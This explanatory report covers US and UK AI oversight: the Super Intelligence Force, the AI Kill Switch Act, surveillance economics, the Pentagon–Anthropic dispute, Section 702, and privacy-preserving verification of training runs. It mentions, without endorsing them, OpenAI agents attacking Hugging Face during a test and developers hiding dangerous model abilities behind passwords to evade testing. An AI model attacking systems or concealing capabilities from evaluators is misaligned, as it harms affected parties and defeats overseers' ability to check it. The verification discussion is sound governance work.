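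### The task force under the intelligence chief

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. He appointed Jay Clayton, who coordinates the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to the announcement, which appears in full in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the force should keep America ahead in AI and protect the interests of all Americans. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

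Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force divided its work at its first meeting, on 15 October. The table combines Clayton's description in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* with the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

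| Work | Who leads it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer | How AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks |
| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office | Risks to essential services |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Coordination among the Justice Department, the commission and other agencies |
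| White House Accord | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | Carrying out the companies' voluntary pledges |
| Risk study | David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models |

The force has 120 days to report to the president, so the report is due about 12 February 2027 if the count began at the first meeting. It must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible downsides of too much regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. But the White House said participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

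A coordinator with access to the president could be useful. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes how the force has to reconcile Cabinet factions that are "fiercely divided" over AI. Clayton can see intelligence about foreign programmes that a civilian regulator might never receive. He also ran the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term and has cited its methods for managing risk as a model for AI, though he has no background in the technology industry.

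Clayton argues that America will deal better with AI's dangers if it develops the technology first. According to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, he calls AI a "national security issue" and rejects a pause because other countries would keep going. This gives him a second conflict of interest. If the force discovers a danger that would take six months to fix, Clayton, as its leader, has to weigh safety against the American lead he has orders to protect.

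Democrats object that a task force can't replace enforceable safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that this one has no durable strategy backed by Congress. Either this president or the next could abolish it. It can still lead to prosecutions, since Clayton says the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that on 5 November the Justice Department created its own task force to work with him, aimed at foreign states, organised crime and fraud. A company's warning about a jailbreak may include a user's name and conversation. If companies send such warnings to a body shared by intelligence, military and law enforcement officials, limits on who may see them will matter as much as the duty to report.

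### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would write the intelligence director's role in AI emergencies into law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

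The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. At the rate of $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million pays for about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Operators would have to be able to stop the model, shut it down or cut off particular users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days.

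If the secretary of homeland security decided that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order the company to act. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The bill doesn't specify what the director should contribute. Intelligence might show whether a foreign government had caused the incident, which would affect the response.

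An incident could be an unintended action by the AI that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. It could also be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The second definition has no minimum level of harm, so a chatbot that persistently flattered its users to keep them talking might meet it, although the bill requires any order to be proportionate.

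Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. For a company earning $500 million a year from its system, or about $1.4 million a day, the fine would be roughly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue.

The bill would also give the government power over individual users' access. Companies would have to be able to suspend anyone the secretary identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service, and an emergency order could require them to do so. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the bill gives the suspended user no appeal. Inspectors could check compliance on site or through the system's operating records. Congress would get a report after each order, but freedom of information laws would not apply to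 what companies submitted, so journalists would have trouble finding out how the government used the power.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government probably can't stop a cyberattack this way. He also expects companies to do no more than meet the official standard. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face, so the bill might not cover the event that prompted it.

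### What AI changes in bulk surveillance

Surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people full time to watch a population of about 16 million. Computers later made it cheap to store messages and easy to search them for a name or keyword, but people still had to read the results to understand them.

AI models can now do much of that reading. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* estimates that a person reads roughly 300 words a minute and a model such as Claude about 75,000. At those rates, one analyst would need 8,300 hours, or more than four working years, to read a million emails of 150 words each, while one copy of the model would need 33 hours. If the analyst costs $50 an hour and the model $1 per million tokens, the analyst would cost about $417,000 and the model $200. At that price, an agency can have every email it holds read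 instead of choosing whose to read.

AI also makes it easier to link records. Companies called data brokers sell phone location records, often without names. Suppose a file covers 10 million phones, of which 1 in 10,000 spend their nights on a particular street and 1 in 10,000 spend their weekdays at a particular office. If the two are unrelated, the number of phones that do both by chance is

10⁷ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1.

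A phone that matches both therefore very probably belongs to the person who lives on that street and works in that office. The agency can then see which clinic, church or union meeting that person visited. Ordinary software could already make such matches from tidy location records. A modern AI model can also use clues that don't fit in a spreadsheet, such as a shop sign in a photograph or a passing mention of a dentist. Some of its matches will be wrong, and people can't correct errors from a search they don't know about.

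American agencies can buy such files without the warrant they might need to demand the same information from a phone company. More than two dozen civil liberties groups asked Congress on 12 November to close this "data broker loophole". In their letter, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, they say AI is making it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to analyse Americans' data. The groups campaign against surveillance, but the arithmetic supports their claim that analysis has become cheaper.

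### What Privacy International found in Britain

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the London campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, investigates how British intelligence agencies use AI. It concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data, and that their tools can probably judge people's attitudes, map their relationships, predict their movements and pick out targets. The group thinks this use of AI may be as significant for surveillance as the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s.

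Privacy International had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' own statements. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6 wrote that they used AI to summarise material and find important information in a "sea of data". The British government reportedly hired Amazon in 2021 to store data for its intelligence agencies. In 2025 it gave a national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technology that may include AI. This is good evidence that the agencies have the money, storage and intention to use AI, but it can't show whose data they have analysed or how well the tools work.

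The group also says when the British government does regulate AI, it exempts the intelligence agencies from many rules, which leaves them with few guardrails. The agencies do face some limits on bulk personal datasets, which are files about many people, most of whom are of no interest to an investigation. Computing's *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws* describes how the agencies sought looser rules in 2023 so they could train AI on these datasets. That year the *Independent Review the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023) considered a "light-touch" system for data that people have little or no expectation of keeping private, and Parliament created one in 2024.

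*Bulk Personal Datasets*, the code of practice for that system, requires that an agency keep or examine a dataset only when doing so is necessary and proportionate, and judicial commissioners have a role in approving authorisations. These are real safeguards, but a dataset that reveals little by itself may reveal a great deal once AI has combined it with others. People's expectation of privacy in each dataset is therefore a poor guide to what an agency can learn from all of them together.

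### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude its products.

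Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. The Pentagon replied that commanders must know software will perform a lawful task when they need it. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence.

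The argument about surveillance depends partly on what "lawful" includes. If an agency can legally buy Americans' location records and have AI analyse them, a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out much of what Anthropic fears. On the other side, voters can remove the politicians who write surveillance law but have no say in a company's terms of service. A supplier could also relax strict terms to win a contract.

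Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Date** | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Whom the law covers** | Adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who could disrupt or manipulate it |
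| **Result** | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and could give no basis for believing the company would sabotage its model. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the second law doesn't require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his opinion that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that openly enforcing restrictions is not a risk the law covers.

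Both rulings stood at the end of September. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it. The panel delayed putting its decision into effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The dispute also matters for the task force because Anthropic has signed the White House Accord, and Michael leads the work on how its signatories should report breaches and jailbreaks. Anthropic would therefore be reporting its security failures to a senior official of the department that blacklisted it. Even if he handled the reports fairly, it would have a reason to disclose as little as it can. Other companies may conclude that refusing an agency's request is risky when the same government oversees them and buys from them.

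### From Snowden's documents to Section 702

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many secret documents. They revealed, among other things, a programme that collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including the numbers, times and lengths but not the conversations. The law allowed the government to demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued in secret that every record was relevant because analysts might need to search any of them, and a court that met in private repeatedly approved the collection. In 2015, after the disclosure, an appeals court rejected that reading and Congress ended the programme. An AI law that let officials demand data "relevant" to a dangerous model could expand the same way if nobody outside the government could see how officials read it.

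Another programme, PRISM, used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to obtain emails and other communications from companies including Google and Facebook. Under Section 702, a special court approves the general scope of collection once a year, and the agencies choose the individual targets, who must be foreigners abroad. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If they collected 3,000 messages of 50 words for each target that year, they would have about a billion messages, which about 500 copies of the model in the earlier example could read in a day.

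The collection includes messages between targets and Americans, and the FBI can search for those Americans without a warrant. The FBI's count of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's office called this 34 per cent rise a slight increase. The true number may be higher. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an opinion article, cites news reports that the court had criticised agencies for finding Americans' messages with filter tools without logging these as searches. The ruling is still secret, so outsiders can't check how many searches the count left out. Overseers of AI could create the same problem if they let an agency decide what counts as a search.

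Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection can continue until 17 March 2027 because the court had approved another year of it in March. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235 to 191 for renewal in April and that the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill in June. Supporters have since tried to attach renewal to a larger bill, possibly the annual defence bill, but the question was still open on 18 November. Opponents want Congress to require a warrant for searches about Americans, though this would not protect foreigners. Senator Ron Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that real reform had never seemed so close.

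The government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. If that is right, ending Section 702 would be a serious loss, and the case for renewal doesn't depend on letting the FBI search for Americans without a warrant. Clayton, one of the main advocates of renewal, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but that internet companies might start refusing to comply. So he is asking for power to make companies hand over their users' messages while he leads the government's talks with the AI industry, which includes several of the companies in PRISM.

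### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to inspect them. UNSCOM had few staff of its own, so governments lent it experts, equipment and intelligence. It needed the help because Iraq was hiding things, including a biological weapons programme that it did not admit to until 1995. The inspectors began listening to Iraqi radio messages to learn where officials were moving banned material.

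The United States also used the inspections for its own purposes. In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, without telling the UN body, and used it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Much of what it intercepted had nothing to do with banned weapons. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and many had dismissed the charge as propaganda.

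The espionage was only one reason the inspections ended. Iraq had obstructed them for years, and the inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing. But reports of the spying gave Iraq a credible reason to keep them out, and none returned until November 2002. For those four years, foreign governments went without their best source of information about Iraq's weapons. The United States and Britain then overestimated those weapons when they made the case for invading in 2003.

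An AI inspectorate would face a similar problem. Without intelligence from governments, its inspectors might not know which building to visit. But a country that admits them would have to consider that an inspector might be spying for a rival, and the secrets in a data centre are easier to copy than a missile. If China or the United States caught an inspector stealing model weights, it could expel the whole team and, like Iraq, would have a believable excuse. UNSCOM's successor hired its inspectors as UN employees instead of borrowing them from governments, so that they would answer to the UN.

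## Safeguards that limit what overseers can learn

Inspectors who answer to the UN may have less reason to spy, but they can still leak the secrets they learn. Another safeguard is to keep them from learning those secrets. An overseer checking whether a training run stayed under a limit needs only a yes or no, not information about the users, the training data or the model's weights.

Nuclear inspectors have tried something similar. Radiation measurements can help confirm that a warhead is genuine, but they also reveal details of its design. Cankaya points to two instruments, CIVET and TRIS, that analyse the measurements internally. CIVET shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

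Harack and colleagues call the ideal version for AI "verifiable confidential computing", in which outsiders can't tell what a data centre's computers did, but the operator can prove it exactly and completely. The researchers know of no system that achieves this, though they think existing hardware could come close.

### Chips that report which program they run

On an ordinary rented computer, the cloud company's software can read whatever its customers' programs keep in memory. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a chip, prevents this. In a common design, the chip encrypts the memory with a key that no software can read, so the cloud company sees only scrambled data.

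The chip can also prove to someone far away which program it started, a process called remote attestation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the parts, which work together roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into the chip and issues certificates that vouch for it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip takes a hash of each piece of software it loads.
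3. The verifier sends a new random number and asks for a report. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and that number, so the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the approved program.
5. If everything matches, the developer releases the keys that unlock its model and data inside the protected area.

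If the approved program counts operations and reveals only the total, the verifier can check the total without seeing the model. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use similar designs to show that they can't read users' AI requests.

Even with a valid report, the program may contain a bug or send data to a computer outside the protected area. The chip may also fail to record a setting that changes what the program does. The security company Trail of Bits emphasised this kind of gap when it audited WhatsApp's design.

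Gloria Z points out that the operator could also run a second, undeclared program on the same machine, so attestation doesn't remove the need for compute accounting.

### Records that stay closed until a challenge

The hashes from Cankaya's network taps are cryptographic commitments. Each binds the operator to a record without revealing its contents, and the operator discloses the record only if the verifier challenges it.

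A hash can still reveal a record that is easy to guess. If a company says only that it ran one of 50 public models, a verifier could hash all 50 names and look for a match. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the record before hashing it and keeps the number secret until a challenge.

Commitments also let a government delay disclosure. A military could commit to a list of its data centres today and reveal the list a year later, when it would be less useful to an enemy. Harack and colleagues suggest that these delays could get shorter as the two sides gain confidence.

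The devices that make the commitments can be very simple. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. Cankaya would build the hashing into fixed circuits that never interpret the contents, so an official couldn't reprogram the device to search messages for a name. He would also leave timestamps out of what the device sends, because their last digits could carry stolen data. A splitter in the optical cable would give the operator a copy of everything the verifier received.

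### A neutral data centre

A computer still has to open the challenged records, and Harack and colleagues propose doing this in a neutral data centre controlled by a third country or an international institution. Both sides would inspect the hardware and watch the building, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each side could read the other's code before it ran, while keeping agreed parts of its own data secret.

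The choice of host matters because the host government could seize the centre. Each side might therefore keep the right to wipe its computers at any time. Using several centres in different countries would prevent any one host from threatening to shut down the whole system.

Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures this information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Cankaya would prefer to keep it in the developer's own building, on at least three separate sets of computers. The developer would trust one set, the verifier another, and a third party the last. No answer would leave the room unless all three agreed.

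Sometimes the software may give an unclear result, and a person will have to look. Harack and colleagues suggest that this assessor could report only yes or no. But the assessor would still remember what they saw, so they might have to accept a ban on working for AI companies or, in an extreme case, live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think such isolation would rarely be workable.

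### Following one training run

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and bans training on instructions for engineering viruses. A developer plans to train the 200-billion-parameter model from the first section, using 10,000 chips for 60 days and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A system that combined these designs could work as follows:

1. The developer declares the size and dates of the run, and commits to its code and training data.
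2. Every hour it saves a snapshot of the weights. The monitoring equipment sends the verifier hashes of the snapshot and of the data used since the last one. This divides the run into 1,440 intervals.
3. After the run, the verifier picks 30 intervals at random.
4. The developer sends the encrypted records for those intervals to the neutral data centre. Computers there check the hashes, repeat each hour of training and compare the result with the next snapshot.
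5. Programs that both sides have approved count the operations, search the sampled data for banned material and test the finished model.
6. The centre announces whether the run passed, then deletes the records.

Repeating 30 hours of work on 10,000 chips takes 300,000 chip-hours, about 2 per cent of the original run. A neutral centre with 500 similar chips could do it in 25 days.

| Party | What it learns | What stays hidden from it |
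|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which intervals the verifier chose; the test code it reviewed; the result | The verifier's secret test questions |
| Verifier | The declared size and dates; the hashes; the result | Weights, training data and the developer's code |
| Host country | When checks happen; how much encrypted data arrives; any published result | The contents of the records and tests |

If the developer had falsified one interval in ten, 30 random checks would catch at least one false interval about 96 per cent of the time. But the developer might need only one false interval to swap in a better model it had trained in secret, and 30 checks would find that interval only about 2 per cent of the time. The centre could guard against this by comparing all the snapshots and repeating the training for any hour in which the weights changed unusually, but it would then have to hold about 576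 terabytes of the developer's most valuable secrets instead of a small sample.

The computers must also reproduce the original arithmetic. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different answer. Cankaya thinks the developer can solve this by recording which hardware and software it used and how it grouped the work. Otherwise the centre would have to tolerate small differences, which a dishonest developer could use to hide data.

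### Whether privacy and verification conflict

Gloria Z calls the choice between verifiability and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy". An auditor could confirm that a company's software checks every user's age and runs a safety filter, without learning anyone's name or reading a conversation. Outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI for surveillance.

This works well for rules about a model's size or identity, or steps its software must carry out. But a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret. Twenty are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰). Harack and colleagues give the example of a verifier that tests whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and so learns how to hide from it.

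The developer could refuse such a test after reading it, but a developer who can read every test can also train a model to pass them all. The developer might also lock dangerous abilities behind a password so that they don't appear during testing. Harack and colleagues suggest letting experts from neutral countries examine the secret tests, or checking them with public software, but don't claim that either fully solves the problem.

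Rules about what people do with AI cause a sharper conflict between privacy and enforcement. A program can scan conversations inside a protected area and report only that 40 of them broke a rule. But if the police want to stop a bomb plot, somebody has to find out who wrote the messages and probably read them. The technology can protect users it doesn't flag, but what happens to flagged users has to be set by law.

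Agents that use the internet are also hard to check. They can send information out and bring it in, and the neutral centre can't recreate every website they visited. Harack and colleagues say their design alone can't verify such work.

### How ready the designs are

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says recent Nvidia chips can already support credible claims about computing at a limited scale, if the work isn't very sensitive. Highly sensitive work will need serious investment in security. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get round the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

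The devices and buildings are less mature than the chips. Cankaya knows of no commercial product that hashes traffic the way his design requires. Training is also harder to monitor than the use of a finished model, because the chips exchange far more data. One reply in a discussion of Cankaya's draft suggests starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards. Harack and colleagues think construction of a neutral data centre could begin immediately, but say some of its security problems have no publicly known solution.

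Remote attestation has a further weakness between rival states because it depends on the chip maker. Anyone with access to the manufacturer's signing keys could produce a valid report for a machine that was running something else. China would have to trust that Nvidia had never given such access to American intelligence, and the United States would have to trust Huawei not to have done the same for Chinese intelligence. Inspectors can't resolve this by opening a chip, because examining the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it.

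Cankaya's three sets of computers avoid this problem because neither side relies on a chip that the other made, but they introduce a small leak. A dishonest verifier could make its computer disagree on purpose and learn one bit each time, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If the agreement allowed ten disagreements a year, the verifier would need 300 billion years to steal the example model's weights, which take up about 3 × 10¹² bits.

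### Using the same hardware for other rules

Negotiators will want equipment that can handle new rules, because AI changes quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that could check a model's size, its safety scores or the kinds of data in its training. Cankaya's network taps are fixed, but the computers that examine the records are programmable, so new software can search old records for violations nobody had thought of.

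A government could use the same flexibility for censorship. Cankaya's examples of rules include a ban on using AI for covert influence campaigns. Officials could widen the ban to cover an opposition party's leaflets, then search several years of stored conversations without installing any new devices.

Requiring both sides to approve new software protects the two states from each other but does little to protect citizens from their own government. China would object to a program that stole Chinese weights, but it has no obvious reason to object to one that searched Americans' messages for the US government. The two governments might even agree to let each other censor.

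Some designs go further and stop a chip from running unless it receives a licence. Baker and colleagues urge caution about tools that both check and enforce rules and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A common way to do this is to divide a digital key among several people. The table assumes five keyholders who act independently. Each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to approve an improper order and a 5 per cent chance of being unable to approve a proper one.

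| Keys needed | Chance that an improper order succeeds | Chance that a proper order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Almost 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring three of the five keys works much better than either extreme. But if one president could dismiss all five keyholders, they would not be independent, and the figures would mean very little.

### Legal limits on overseers

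Laws can limit which records overseers collect, who may use them and for how long. The table lists the main options.

| Safeguard | A possible rule for AI | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| High compute threshold | Cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months | Cheaper computing brings more people under a fixed limit |
| Limit on purpose | Use the records only to enforce the AI law | A broad exception for national security |
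| Limit on retention | Delete customer records after two years unless an investigation needs them | Another agency keeps a copy |
| Warrant | A judge must approve access to conversations | The judge hears only the government's side |
| Separate regulator | Police and intelligence agencies can't search its files | A task force shares the files anyway |
| Shared keys | Three of five independent bodies must approve an order | One politician appoints all five |
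| Expiry date | The power ends after four years unless lawmakers renew it | Lawmakers attach renewal to a bill they have to pass |
| Public reporting | Publish the number of searches, refusals and mistakes | The agency decides what counts as a search |

The compute threshold probably protects the most people, because a regulator can't misuse records it never collects. Baker and colleagues leave smaller projects out of their proposals, but they accept that a dangerous use of AI might not need thousands of chips, so the threshold could also exempt some dangerous projects from oversight.

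Separating the regulator from the police and the intelligence agencies also creates a problem, because an AI regulator that discovered a planned attack would need to tell somebody. The law could allow it to pass on evidence of a specific, serious threat but bar the police from searching its database for unrelated crimes. The American task force under the intelligence director currently combines these functions.

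Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider a power, but collection can continue for months after the power expires, as it has under Section 702. An AI law could avoid this by ending every authorisation on the same day as the power itself.

### What bank rules achieve in practice

Banks have followed know-your-customer rules for decades, and their experience shows that such limits can weaken over time. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972, when $10,000 was worth about $75,000 in 2024 money, and still hadn't raised it by 2024. Inflation had therefore extended the rule to much smaller transactions without any vote to widen it.

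A compute threshold can change in the same way. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $140 million cost of renting 10²⁶ FLOP of computing would fall below $5 million within ten years. Lawmakers could require a review whenever the number of companies above the threshold passed, say, 50.

Limits on access to bank records have had mixed results. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally requires U.S. federal agencies to notify customers and give them a chance to object before obtaining their bank records. Since the 1990s, however, banks have had to send the Treasury reports of suspicious activity. The government needs no warrant for these reports, and the bank may not tell the customer about them.

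A bank can face a large fine for missing a suspicious transaction but risks much less by reporting an innocent one. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. Investigators have used such reports against drug traffickers and fraudsters. But an AI company with the same incentives would probably report any user whose questions looked slightly odd.

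Banks also avoid customers who seem risky or expensive to check. The Charity & Security Network, an association of nonprofits, found in 2017 that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks, such as delayed transfers or closed accounts. Under similar rules for computing, a cloud company might refuse a small foreign university because checking its owners would cost more than the sale was worth. A right to a written reason for the refusal and to an appeal would help such customers.

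Even well-guarded files can leak. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and its partners published an investigation based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports. It usefully showed the public how large banks had moved suspect money, but the reports also named people who had not been convicted of any crime.

### Who maintains the safeguards

Technical safeguards need maintenance. When researchers find a flaw in a chip's security software, auditors must immediately stop accepting reports from machines that haven't installed the fix. If installing it would close a busy data centre for a week, the owner will ask for more time. Gloria Z says an attacker should look first for this kind of complacency. To refuse the owner's request, a regulator needs engineers, money and authority.

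Citizens also need someone to inspect the system for them. Harack and colleagues suggest that a country could build its own neutral facility, where industry and civil society groups would check the hardware and the code. The regulator could then show that it cannot expose private data, instead of asking people to trust it.

Those groups would need a legal right to enter the building, enough money to hire specialists, and a court that could block a program they objected to. If a government could replace the groups with its own supporters, it could approve software that searched for its critics, and the chips would still correctly report that they were running the approved program.
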